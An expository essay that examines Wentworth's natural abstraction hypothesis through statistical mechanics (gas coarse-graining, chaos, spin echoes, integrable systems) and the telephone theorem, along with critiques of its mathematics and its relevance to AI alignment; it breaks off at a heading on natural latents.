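# Physical coarse-graining as an argument that abstractions are features of the world

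## What would make an abstraction a feature of the world?

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a physical system with a less detailed one. The usual example is a box of gas. Each molecule has a position and a momentum, and each of those takes three numbers to describe. Frigg and Werndl, in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, put the number of molecules in such systems at around 6 × 10²³, so a full description takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. But an engineer can work out the pressure on the walls from just the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules, and very little else about the gas is useful to anyone outside the box.

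John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), thinks most systems are like a gas in having small summaries that their physics largely determines. He also thinks that ordinary human concepts such as "tree" are mostly summaries of this kind, and that other minds will arrive at the same ones. He calls this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its main support comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its particles. The argument is strongest for gases. It is much less clear how far it applies to trees, companies and moral values, and the answer depends partly on what one means by calling an abstraction a feature of the world.

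### Terms from the box of gas

A *microstate* is a complete description of a system. For the gas, it specifies the position and momentum of every molecule at one instant. A *macrovariable* is a quantity such as temperature, and a *macrostate* is the set of all microstates that share the values of a few chosen macrovariables, such as volume, energy and particle number. A *coarse-graining* is any rule that maps many detailed states to one less detailed state. For example, a rule could record only which half of the box each molecule is in, or only the total energy.

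Every coarse-graining rule sorts microstates into cells, and how it groups them matters more than what the cells are called. Shalizi and Moore note in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume define the same macrostates as temperature and entropy. A physicist who measures one pair therefore doesn't disagree with a physicist who measures the other.

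Most coarse-grainings are useless. In this hypothesis, a *summary* is a function of a system's state that keeps all or nearly all of the information useful for a given set of predictions (statisticians call it a sufficient statistic). A *query* is what an observer wants to predict. Temperature, volume and particle number form a good summary for the query "what will the pressure be in an hour?" but a worthless one for "where will this molecule be in a nanosecond?"

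Information theory measures how much a summary leaves out. Its unit is the bit, the amount one learns from the toss of a fair coin. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X, H[X] = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits needed to specify X. Baez (2024), in *What is Entropy?*, calculates that someone who knows the macrostate of hydrogen at standard temperature and pressure still lacks about 23 bits of information per molecule, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ bits per mole.

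Shalizi and Moore make a similar comparison for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and particle number, where the internal energy is the only macrovariable that fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰. The *mutual information* between two quantities, I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y], is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The argon's energy is a function of its microstate, so the two share exactly 33.3 bits, and knowing the energy removes almost none of the uncertainty about the microstate. But the energy now and the energy a millisecond later share 28.9 bits, so knowing the current energy removes most of the uncertainty about its later value.

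A *conserved quantity* does not change as the system evolves, such as the total energy of a gas in a sealed and insulated box. *Scale separation* is a wide gap between the sizes or speeds of microscopic and macroscopic processes. For example, a molecule of air hits another within a fraction of a nanosecond, while a tyre goes flat over weeks. Two things A and B are *conditionally independent* given a third, Z, when someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about A from B, or in symbols P(A, B | Z) = P(A | Z) P(B | Z). In Wentworth's example of an electronic circuit, given a resistor's voltage and current, the motion of its molecules gives no further information about the motion of molecules in a distant component.

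### The hypothesis and its parts

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the claim into three:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can carry all the information that is relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

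He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He considers convergence closer to a mathematical claim, one that theorems about learning systems might someday establish, though he expects that experiments will be needed to find out which theorems to look for.

Wentworth's examples of abstractability are mostly mechanical. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes a water bottle using about six parameters for its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid. A sled on a slope has billions of properties that could conceivably affect its speed, but perhaps only a dozen do. The sled is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that one query, fixed in advance, has a short list of relevant variables.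 A different query could have a quite different list.

Wentworth supports human-compatibility by appealing to how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples. Children must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings a word might refer to, and natural abstractions would explain where those groupings come from. But the brain structure humans share would explain this too, and agreement among humans cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

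Wentworth's interest is practical. People describe what they want in terms of trees, cars and other people, never quantum fields, so an AI that is to pursue human goals needs something inside it that corresponds to those terms. If convergence holds, it will already be there, in a form that researchers could learn to recognise. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) hopes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good target among them, and redirect the AI's search process towards it. The hypothesis could be useful even if human values are not natural abstractions, because researchers could still expect to find many other human concepts in simple form inside the AI. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) observe in *Natural Abstractions* that if the hypothesis is false, it may make sense to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

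Chan and colleagues also separate convergence from another claim that discussions of the hypothesis often conflate with it. They call this claim the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which holds that natural abstractions are functions of information a system carries many times over. A gear's rotation speed is redundant in this sense because one can estimate it from any small patch of metal, whereas the velocity of a single atom can't be estimated from distant patches. Wentworth later combined redundancy and conditional independence in a single mathematical object, the natural latent.

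Minds might converge on the same abstractions because they resemble one another, whatever the physics of redundancy. Redundancy also doesn't single out the quantities people have concepts for. A gear's temperature is as redundant as its rotation speed, and so is any weighted sum of the two, yet nobody has a concept for three parts rotation speed to two parts temperature. To get from redundant information to concepts, the hypothesis must also assume that the usable abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with clear gaps between them. Chan and colleagues found no result that showed this.

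### Three senses of "feature of the world"

Suppose that energy, volume and particle number summarize a gas. The further claim that this summary belongs to the gas and not to the physicist could mean at least three things.

The most modest answer, the *fixed-summary* reading, is that the dynamics determine the summary once somebody has chosen the variables. Shalizi and Moore start with whatever an observer can measure, and group together histories of measurements that lead to the same probabilities for all future measurements. The resulting groups are the coarsest that lose no predictive information, and they are essentially unique, so the observer does not choose them. For example, an observer who records only the position of a particle moving at constant velocity cannot predict its next position from the present one, but can from the last two. The observer therefore has to keep track of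 velocity, whether or not it was of any interest.

A stronger claim, the *fixed-variables* reading, is that the dynamics also determine the variables, so nobody has to choose them. Wentworth seems to have this in mind when he writes that the gas's short list of parameters "is a property of the physical gas", the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Shalizi and Moore reject this reading. Physicists describe the same fluid by its overall averages or by its density from place to place, and both descriptions are well tested. If the physics alone determined the variables, only one level of description should be available. In their view, the two coexist because physicists use them to answer different questions.

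The strongest claim is that every capable mind will in fact use the summary. The alignment plan needs this *shared-use* reading, which does not follow from the fixed-summary reading. *Abstractions are not Natural* shows why with a toy game. Two agents play on a board of 36 black or white pixels, each moving a cursor and flipping the pixel under it. Both see the same board, and both are limited to a short program. One scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. The other scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner square. Given the score, the rules of the game determine what is worth tracking. A short program for the first agent has to distinguish top from bottom, and a short program for the second has to distinguish rim from centre. Both summaries are objective, but neither agent has any use for the other's.

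Replying in the comments on the essay, Wentworth accepts that a failure to converge among minds with different goals would count against the hypothesis, but only if the minds are general-purpose and capable. He holds that a mind can avoid natural abstractions only by using exponentially more computation or by being wrong. He also argues that differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. Humans, for example, cannot see radio waves or infrared but have come to use both concepts.

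This is a fair answer to the pixel game, whose players are about as narrow as agents can be. Another commenter added that if both agents played on one board, each would need the other's regions to predict the other's moves. But the original reply limits the convergence claim to sufficiently general minds. Unless someone can say in advance how general a mind must be, any failure to converge can be attributed to a lack of capability.

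Shared use can also hold where the fixed-variables reading fails. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares this to sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because fast swimmers face similar physical constraints in water. The shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved a different body for fast swimming. Learning systems may likewise agree on a concept because they had similar data and limits, and disagree once those change. Agreement between minds is therefore weak evidence about the world until we know how different the minds were.

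### The physical argument in five steps

The argument for the hypothesis starts with facts about matter and ends with a conclusion about minds. Steps 1 to 3 below follow the mechanism that Chan and colleagues identify in Wentworth's work. Step 4 follows their explanation of why different minds should want the same information.

1. **Local interaction.** Things act directly only on their neighbours, so any influence on something distant has to pass through everything in between.
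2. **Loss of detail.** Noise and chaos destroy most of the information about a system's microstate on the way.
3. **Survival of a few quantities.** A small number of quantities, conserved or nearly so, come through and remain useful for prediction far away.
4. **Shared need.** Capable minds mostly want to predict and influence things at a distance from themselves, so they need the quantities that survive.
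5. **Shared concepts.** Therefore capable minds will come to use the same concepts, and those concepts will be summaries built from the surviving quantities.

Step 1 is the least controversial, but "distant" needs a definition. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth defines it using nested boundaries, each drawn so that what is inside affects what is outside only through the boundary. What counts as distant then depends on where one draws the boundaries. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of a house with a directional antenna that beams out *The Simpsons*. The episode survives in full along the beam and not at all in other directions. Wentworth accepts this and treats the episode as an abstraction local to the beam, much as a gear's rotation speed is local to the gearbox.

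Step 2 relies on the facts that measurements have finite precision and that chaotic motion makes later events depend on ever finer digits of the starting state. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* extends the point to superintelligences, whose instruments would also have limited precision.

The important word in step 3 is "few". It is easy to believe that something survives, but whether the survivors are few enough to serve as concepts is a separate question, and Chan and colleagues point out that Wentworth's theorems put no limit on their number. One can count them for a gas, but nobody has counted them for a forest or an economy.

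Step 4 goes beyond physics. Chan and colleagues give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction but can ignore the movement of each hair, because the effects of that movement fade long before they reach the mouse. The same would be true of a bird or a dog watching the cat, but not of a flea. The premise is plausible for minds that live at similar scales and interact with the world in broadly similar ways, and it gets weaker the less those conditions hold.

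Even if all four premises hold, step 5 does not follow logically, because two minds can hold the same information in forms that neither could read in the other. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes an agent that behaves optimally but encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs, so that its inner workings look like pure noise. He expects evolution and machine training to disfavour such designs, because both tend to select strategies that still work after small changes to the data or the system. This expectation is about learning, and the physics of gases does not bear on it. In his 2025 plan, Wentworth says that how trained networks represent the structure of their environment is still a wide-open question.

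## Why do a few numbers summarize a gas?

Wentworth uses a gas to illustrate steps 2 and 3 of the argument, the loss of detail and the survival of a few quantities. In this model, the molecules are small balls that bounce off one another and off the walls of a sealed box. An observer measures every position and velocity with very small errors. Each collision multiplies the errors, so the observer soon cannot say where any molecule is or how fast it is moving. But collisions don't change the total energy, because they only pass energy from one molecule to another. An observer who knew the total energy to within one percent at the start still knows it to within one percent an hour later. Collisions don't change the number of molecules or the volume of the box either.

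### How fast a forecast fails

Suppose two molecules of diameter d are about to collide, and the observer's estimate of where they will touch is off by a small distance δ. The estimated direction of the line joining their centres is then off by an angle of about δ/d, and the predicted paths after the collision are off by a similar angle. Over the distance ℓ to the next collision, this produces a position error of about δℓ/d. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by roughly ℓ/d.

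*Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (Givental, 2026) estimates that a molecule in air is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, travels about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions, and collides about five billion times a second. The ratio of the distance between collisions to the molecule's diameter, ℓ/d, is therefore about 300. The effective factor by which an error grows per collision is several times smaller, because some flights are shorter than average and an occasional collision shrinks the error.

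Suppose an error in a molecule's position grows 100-fold from one collision to the next. An error of one billionth of a molecular diameter at the first collision becomes a tenth of a diameter by the fifth. It passes a full diameter on the next flight, a little under a nanosecond after the first collision. From then on, the observer doesn't know which molecules will collide.

Better instruments help very little, because the time gained grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by one and a half collisions, or 0.3 nanoseconds. Givental starts with an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which physicists doubt that length means anything, and assumes that each collision multiplies the error only tenfold. The error still reaches the size of a molecule after 25 collisions and a metre after 35, which takes about 10 nanoseconds.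 Isolating the gas well enough would be just as hopeless. Givental cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of electrons at the edge of the visible universe makes the collisions unpredictable after a few dozen.

In quantum mechanics, a more precise position means a less precise velocity, so predictions about real molecules cannot start from a position error as small as a billionth of a diameter. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, choose the trade-off that minimizes the uncertainty at the next collision, then count the collisions before that uncertainty grows to the size of the colliding objects. They get 25 collisions for bumper cars, 8 for billiard balls, and less than one for water and air. In air the smallest achievable uncertainty is 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ metres, about eighteen times the molecular radius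 they assume, so nobody could predict even the next collision. *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021) gives a similar account of dilute gases. Molecules that start out well localized soon spread out and become entangled, which means that no separate description of each one is complete.

So in air, the model of molecules as balls on definite paths fails before chaos has had much effect. This changes Wentworth's mechanism but strengthens his conclusion about superintelligence, since no amount of intelligence can overcome the uncertainty principle. The conclusion assumes that the observer measures the gas once and then forecasts, whereas someone who kept instruments in the gas could keep learning about it.

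### The forecast that remains

An observer who knows only the energy, particle number and volume has no reason to favour any microstate that fits them over any other. Treating them all as equally likely gives the distribution with the highest entropy. For a single molecule, it means that every position in the box is equally likely and that the velocity v follows the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution:

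f(v) = (m / 2πkT)^(3/2) · exp(−m|v|² / 2kT)

Here m is the molecule's mass, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The exponential appears because a fast molecule leaves less energy for the others, and the number of ways they can share the remainder falls exponentially with the fast molecule's energy. In a gas of single atoms, the total energy fixes the temperature through E = (3/2)NkT, and the pressure follows as P = NkT/V. These formulas don't depend on the observer's intelligence, so a superintelligence would make the same forecast as a physics student.

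Collisions between molecules conserve momentum, but it is not on the list because the walls push on the gas and change its total momentum. Knowing that the gas initially drifted to the left therefore doesn't help an observer predict its drift much later.

Growing errors do not by themselves justify the equal-likelihood assumption. In *Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy, and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, van Beijeren, van Zon and Dorfman calculate how quickly knowledge of a gas's starting state stops being useful for prediction, for a thin gas of hard balls. The leading term of their formula agrees well with computer simulations. For balls with the size and spacing of air molecules, an observer would need about ten more bits of initial detail per molecule to extend a forecast by the average time between collisions and keep it equally sharp. But they warn that the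 method cannot show that the gas eventually visits every state with the same energy. The states might fall into separate regions that the gas never crosses between, and the summary would then have to include the region the gas started in. There is some evidence that forces softer than those between hard balls leave small regions of regular motion, and van Beijeren and colleagues leave open whether these matter when the number of molecules is large.

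"Loss" of information is also shorthand, because no information is destroyed. Newton's laws run equally well backwards, so the exact present state determines the exact past state. The observer's knowledge of individual molecules becomes knowledge of relations among them, which link the leading digits of their positions and velocities to digits far too small to measure. Wentworth compares this to tossing two coins in secret and announcing only that they match. The listener learns one bit, but nothing about either coin alone.

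### Sensitive and insensitive functions

Wentworth has since generalized the argument beyond gases. Suppose a function takes a million bits as input and returns one bit, and a separate coin toss sets the output for each possible input. An observer who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits knows almost nothing about the output.

There are 2⁵⁰ ways to fill in the missing bits, and about half of them give an output of 1. If the share differs from half by a small amount δ, the observer's uncertainty about the output is about 1 − (2/ln 2)δ² bits. The average value of δ² is 2⁻⁵⁰/4, so the observer's expected information about the output is about 2⁻⁵⁰/(2 ln 2) bits, less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit, even though the observer knows 99.995 percent of the input.

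Almost every function of many bits behaves this way, since a random choice will almost certainly produce one that does. The exceptions are functions such as a majority vote. With 50 bits missing out of a million, the observer still knows the number of ones to within 50 and can nearly always name the winner. The energy of a gas resembles a vote count, because it is a sum to which each molecule contributes a little. The position of a given molecule a microsecond from now resembles the random function. On this view, natural abstractions are the rare insensitive functions of a system's state, and chaos is one of several processes that make everything else sensitive. (Pseudorandom number generators do something similar to observers with limited computing power.)

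The generalization explains why a little ignorance can be as bad as a lot. It is a weaker guide to the physical world, whose laws are nothing like a table of coin tosses. Over short times the future of a gas is a smooth function of its present state, and even over long times some quantities are much more sensitive to that state than others. Wentworth acknowledges that he would need a general method for ranking a system's quantities from sensitive to insensitive, including those in between. He doesn't have one, and a gas has many quantities in between.

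### When is the short summary complete?

In his 2025 plan, Wentworth says that energy, particle number and volume are all an observer can use to predict a gas "after a relatively-short time". A nanosecond is long enough for information about the molecules' paths to become useless. But someone who stirs the air in a box and closes the lid can predict that it will still be swirling a second later, and the three numbers do not include the swirl.

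An eddy fades because molecules wander between faster and slower layers of air and carry momentum with them. The wandering is slow, since each molecule changes direction billions of times a second. If the air is not moving fast enough to become turbulent, an eddy of width L shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in a time of

t ≈ L² / (π²ν)

where ν is the kinematic viscosity, which measures how quickly momentum spreads through a fluid. For air it is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. A box 10 centimetres wide then has time scales that differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion:

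| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a molecule between collisions | 0.2 nanoseconds |
| Growth of an error from a billionth of a diameter to a full one | 1 nanosecond |
| Sound crossing the box | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Decay of a 1-millimetre eddy | 7 milliseconds |
| Decay of a 10-centimetre eddy | 70 seconds |

On timescales between nanoseconds and minutes, the right summary is a set of fields: the density, average velocity and temperature of the air at each place. Around each point, the molecules' velocities follow a Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution centred on the local average velocity. Given these local values, the molecules are very nearly independent of one another, which later allows Wentworth to treat temperature as a natural latent. The fields are local versions of conserved quantities. Mass, momentum and energy can leave a small region only by moving to a neighbouring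 one, which takes time. The summary therefore includes momentum in the short run, although the walls eventually remove it.

How many numbers are needed to summarize the air in the box depends on how far ahead the observer wants to forecast. Describing the air millimetre by millimetre takes a million cells with five numbers in each: density, temperature and three components of velocity. The millimetre eddies fade after about 7 milliseconds, and by 0.7 seconds centimetre cells are enough, which cuts the total to about 5,000 numbers. Three numbers are enough only after several minutes. Even five million is tiny next to the roughly 1.5 × 10²³ needed to describe every molecule, so Wentworth is right that the summary is far smaller than the system, but for shorter forecasts it is more than a handful of numbers.

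Mathematicians have recently justified this intermediate summary rigorously. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, start from hard spheres that obey Newton's laws and derive Boltzmann's equation, which tracks only the density of molecules at each position and velocity. From there they derive the standard equations of fluid flow. Oscar Lanford had derived Boltzmann's equation from hard spheres in 1975, but only for very short times. The summary doesn't depend on treating molecules as hard spheres. Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, extend the long-time result to molecules that repel each other softly over a short distance. They also describe an OpenAI preprint of October 2026 that covers forces with an attractive part.

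These theorems concern an ideal limit, with ever more molecules of ever smaller size, and they assume that the molecules start out nearly independent. The explicit error bound of Deng, Hani and Ma does not extend to a real box of air. For molecules of realistic size, it requires the collision rate, in suitable units, to be much less than 2, but the rate in the 10-centimetre box is about 250,000. Experiments give better reason than the theorem to trust the fluid equations in that box.

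A forum question, *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, shows how easily people confuse the time scales. A forecaster knows everything about one mole of argon in a cubic-metre box, except that the position of one atom is uncertain by one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres). The question is whether the forecaster can say which half of the box will hold more atoms in 20 seconds. The person who posted it thought chaos would make the forecast no better than a coin toss, while another user expected more than 99.999 percent accuracy.

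Chaos does spread the error. In a solvable model gas, *Generalized quantum measurement* finds that the number of affected particles doubles with each round of collisions, until a change to one particle visibly alters the density. But the two halves already differ slightly at the start, and that imbalance moves back and forth as a sound wave. The argon is about one-fortieth as dense as it would be at atmospheric pressure, so its kinematic viscosity is about forty times higher, and the formula for eddies gives a decay time of about three minutes. Sound waves of that length fade at a similar rate if the walls are perfectly smooth. After 20 seconds most of the original imbalance should remain, along with some new, unpredictable imbalance, so the forecaster should be right clearly more than half the time but much less than 99.999 percent of the time.

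### Spin echoes

The observer's knowledge of the molecules survives in relations among them that nobody can measure, but in some systems an experimenter can recover such knowledge. Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, placed a liquid such as glycerine in a strong magnetic field. Some atomic nuclei behave like small spinning magnets, and a short radio pulse tips them so that they rotate together and produce a signal in a coil. The field is slightly stronger in some parts of the liquid than in others, so some nuclei rotate faster than the rest. They fall out of step, their contributions cancel and the signal fades. Hahn applied a second pulse a time τ after the first. There was no signal for a further interval τ, and then it reappeared.

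In *Free Nuclear Induction*, Hahn compares the nuclei to runners who set off together at different speeds. They soon seem to be scattered at random around the track. At a gunshot, they all turn around and run back, each at the same speed as before, and they reach the starting line together. The order had remained in the relation between each runner's speed and position. *Information in statistical physics* explains that in the liquid, the order lies in the correlation between each spin's direction and the strength of the field at its location.

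Just before the second pulse, the total magnetization is zero. It would also be zero in a sample whose nuclear spins really did point in random directions, but that sample would give no echo. Total magnetization is therefore not enough to predict how a sample will behave for anyone who can apply a second pulse.

Philosophers of physics have argued over whether this discredits coarse-graining altogether. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) sets out the case that John Blatt, and later Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead, made against it. Coarse-graining is supposed to be harmless because nobody can tell a system that only looks relaxed from one that is, but here somebody can. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) answers that Ridderbos and Redhead blur the description again at each step, and that no later calculation can undo repeated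 blurring. If one instead follows the exact state and blurs it only at the moment of interest, the order returns at the expected time. This defends coarse-graining as a way of describing the sample, but it doesn't help an observer who recorded only the magnetization and has to forecast from that.

The echo is a weaker objection to the argument about gases. Nuclei in a liquid hardly influence each other's rotation, so the angles between them grow steadily instead of exponentially, and one crude pulse reverses them all. Reversing a gas would require reversing the velocity of every molecule. If each collision amplified errors a hundredfold, an error of a billionth of a molecular diameter would spoil the reversal within about five collisions. The nuclear echo also fades, because nuclei exchange energy with their surroundings and drift into parts of the liquid where the field is different. Hahn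 compared this to runners tiring, changing speed erratically or dropping out. A second pulse can recover the hidden order only for a limited time, from a fraction of a millisecond to several seconds depending on the liquid.

### The quantum Newton's cradle

Even without any intervention, a few numbers may fail to summarize a gas. In 2006 Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss used laser light to confine rubidium atoms in narrow tubes. Each tube held between 40 and 250 atoms, which could move only along its length. They set the atoms swinging in two groups that repeatedly passed through each other, like the balls in a Newton's cradle. In an ordinary gas, a few collisions per atom would have produced a Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. These atoms showed no noticeable approach to equilibrium after thousands of collisions. *Putting equilibrium on hold* (Dumé, 2006) described this as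 the first gas that never reaches equilibrium, which is somewhat more than an experiment of finite length can show.

Ordinary balls illustrate the likely reason. When two equal balls collide head-on along a line, they swap velocities. The list of all the velocities stays the same, so a gas of N balls on a line has N conserved quantities, while a gas in a box has very few. Physicists call systems with this many conserved quantities integrable. The quantum version has more complicated conserved quantities, but again about as many as there are atoms.

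The maximum-entropy recipe still works if one includes every conserved quantity, but the summary is then about as long as a list of the atoms' velocities, so it no longer compresses the description. Givental also points out that errors in integrable systems grow only in proportion to time, not exponentially, and he regards these systems as largely immune to the indeterminism he finds in gases. For example, the position of a planet on an undisturbed orbit is not conserved, but astronomers can predict it far ahead.

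Exact integrability is rare. According to Penn State's account, Weiss says that physicists know of only a handful of integrable systems with many particles, and that nobody had observed one in an experiment before. Small departures from integrability let a system return to equilibrium. *Stanford researchers investigate behavior in quantum systems with a toy-inspired technique*, from Stanford News, describes a later cradle with about 700 tubes of around 50 atoms each, which Benjamin Lev's group used to study how such a system settles down. Ordinary air, whose molecules hit each other at every angle in three dimensions, is far from integrable.

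The argument from gases therefore requires strong chaos, a short list of conserved quantities, and an observer who cannot access the fine correlations. Chaos alone does not make the list short, as Wentworth grants. If a system had a mole of variables, a summary only ten million variables shorter would be of little use, and he thinks only observation can show how short the summaries of other systems are.

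## What do the theorems about information at a distance prove?

Unlike a gas, most systems have no known list of conserved quantities, so Wentworth has looked for theorems that apply to any system whose parts affect only their neighbours. His telephone theorem is about the information that survives over long distances in such a system. He and David Lorell later proved a set of theorems about two minds that make the same predictions. These theorems give conditions under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from the other's.

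### A chain of shells

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of trying to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster can be enclosed in a series of larger and larger closed surfaces, extending out to the thermometer. Because interactions are local, the toaster can affect the thermometer only through whatever crosses each surface in turn.

Let M₀ be the state of the toaster, and let M₁, M₂, M₃, ... be everything that crosses the successive surfaces during the period of interest. Someone who knows all of M₁ learns nothing more about M₂ from M₀. Likewise, each shell further out depends on the earlier ones only through the shell just inside it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The shells can also be moments in time. The molecules in a sealed box at noon can affect the molecules at two o'clock only through the state of the box at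 one o'clock.

The name comes from the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. The air can change the message's form as well as garble it. Air a metre away is cooler than the toaster, but an observer who knows by how much can correct for the difference. Only unpredictable changes, such as those from small air currents, destroy information.

### What survives the journey

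The proof begins with the mutual information between the toaster and each shell. A later shell cannot contain information about the toaster that the earlier shells lacked, so

I[M₀;M₁] ≥ I[M₀;M₂] ≥ I[M₀;M₃] ≥ … ≥ 0

If the first of these numbers is finite, the sequence approaches a limit, because it never rises and cannot fall below zero. The loss at each step therefore shrinks towards zero. The loss between shell n and shell n+1 is I[M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁], the information shell n adds about the toaster for someone who already knows shell n+1. Once this is close to zero, the two shells support almost the same conclusions about the toaster.

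Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the toaster's possible states after seeing shell n. Far enough out, fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) are nearly equal, so the surviving information is in a quantity that has the same value in one shell as in the next. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Chan and colleagues formally proved a version in which fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the information shell n has about M₀ and converges to a limit as n grows. For a sealed box of gas, Wentworth identifies the constraints with the conserved quantities.

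For example, each shell in a chain might hold two bits, the first of which flips with probability 0.1 at every step while the second is copied exactly. After n steps, the first bit differs from its original value with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. It carries 0.53 bits of information about that value after one step, 0.08 bits after five, and 0.0001 bits after 20. The second bit carries 1 bit of information about its original value at every step. An observer 20 steps away who wants to know how the chain began can therefore ignore the first bit almost entirely.

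The surviving quantity can be spread across many places. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Suppose every cut adds an independent error of about a millimetre. If each string were copied only once, the errors would accumulate until the original length was lost. But the number of strings doubles each time, so the new errors increasingly cancel in the average. Successive generations add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the variance of the average, in square millimetres, and the total never exceeds 1. Even after a thousand generations, the average estimates the original length as accurately as a single first copy would. The averages of successive generations get ever closer together, even though no string exactly matches its parent. Wentworth suspects that every constraint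 that becomes exact only in the limit works through this kind of averaging, but he has not proved it.

### What the telephone theorem leaves out

In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Leon Lang, one of Chan's co-authors, gave what he called an uncharitable summary. To predict M₀ from a distant shell, one only needs the probabilities that the shell implies for M₀, and those probabilities eventually converge because information cannot keep being lost forever. Lang thought the first part was a tautology. The proof assumes nothing about physics except the chain, so it cannot identify the surviving quantities in a system that nobody has studied. Lang also pointed out that the theorem holds the toaster fixed and varies the shell. It therefore describes what we can learn about one source from distant things, and he doubted that it showed what an observer could safely forget about nearby things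 when predicting many distant ones.

The theorem also puts no limit on how much information survives. Shells that each held a trillion bits and passed them all on without error would meet every condition, and the summary would be a trillion bits long. The rubidium atoms in the quantum Newton's cradle are a real system that behaves somewhat like this. Wentworth nevertheless wrote in 2021 that his claim about small summaries was "basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with their dimension, meaning how many numbers they contain. Chan and colleagues objected that small dimension was the whole content of the claim.

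Another of Wentworth's theorems, which generalizes the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics, assumes that short summaries exist rather than proving that they do. If a large system with sparse connections has a short summary, then most of its variables must follow probability distributions from a simple family that includes the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. Wentworth hoped to show that redundant information always leads to distributions of this kind. His proof failed, and he told Chan and colleagues that he thought the claim itself was 80 percent likely to be false.

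A further problem is that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear whose rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it could matter in another galaxy. In the limit, the rotation speed counts as a detail that washes out, just like the motion of a single atom. Adding a third bit to the chain, one that flips with probability 0.001 per step, gives a rough model of the gear:

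| Steps | Flips 1 time in 10 | Flips 1 time in 1,000 | Copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.99 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.0001 bits | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ bits | 0.56 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.013 bits | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | almost none | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits | 1 bit |

An observer 20 steps away needs the slow bit, even though it counts as lost under the theorem. Most things people have words for, such as trees and gears, are like the slow bit because they don't last forever. The proof does give a crude bound for finite chains. If a chain starts with one bit of information, at most 100 of its steps can each lose more than a hundredth of a bit. But those steps could come anywhere in the chain, and the bound doesn't identify what survives between them.

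In a 2023 reply to Chan and colleagues, Wentworth conceded much of this. He agreed that abstractions belong to finite distances, and said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to them. He also agreed that he had been overexcited when he called the claim about small summaries proven. His intuition from physics had been that few quantities would be exactly preserved, but he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

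Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a harsher review the same month. He too had pursued the hope that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be rougher versions of what energy is for a gas. But he found that Wentworth's mathematics gave this hope little support, and thought Wentworth had oversold the mathematics.

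Soares concentrated on a related theorem, which would define the concept of a window as the information about one window that can be learned from all the others. He found a counterexample, and Wentworth answered that the theorem required infinitely many variables. Soares then constructed an infinite case in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in ever larger finite cases. Physicists often treat a large system as infinite, but they rely on the finite answers approaching the infinite one. If they don't, the theorem doesn't apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. Soares thought that someone could probably repair the theorem. He also guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used.

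### Natural latents

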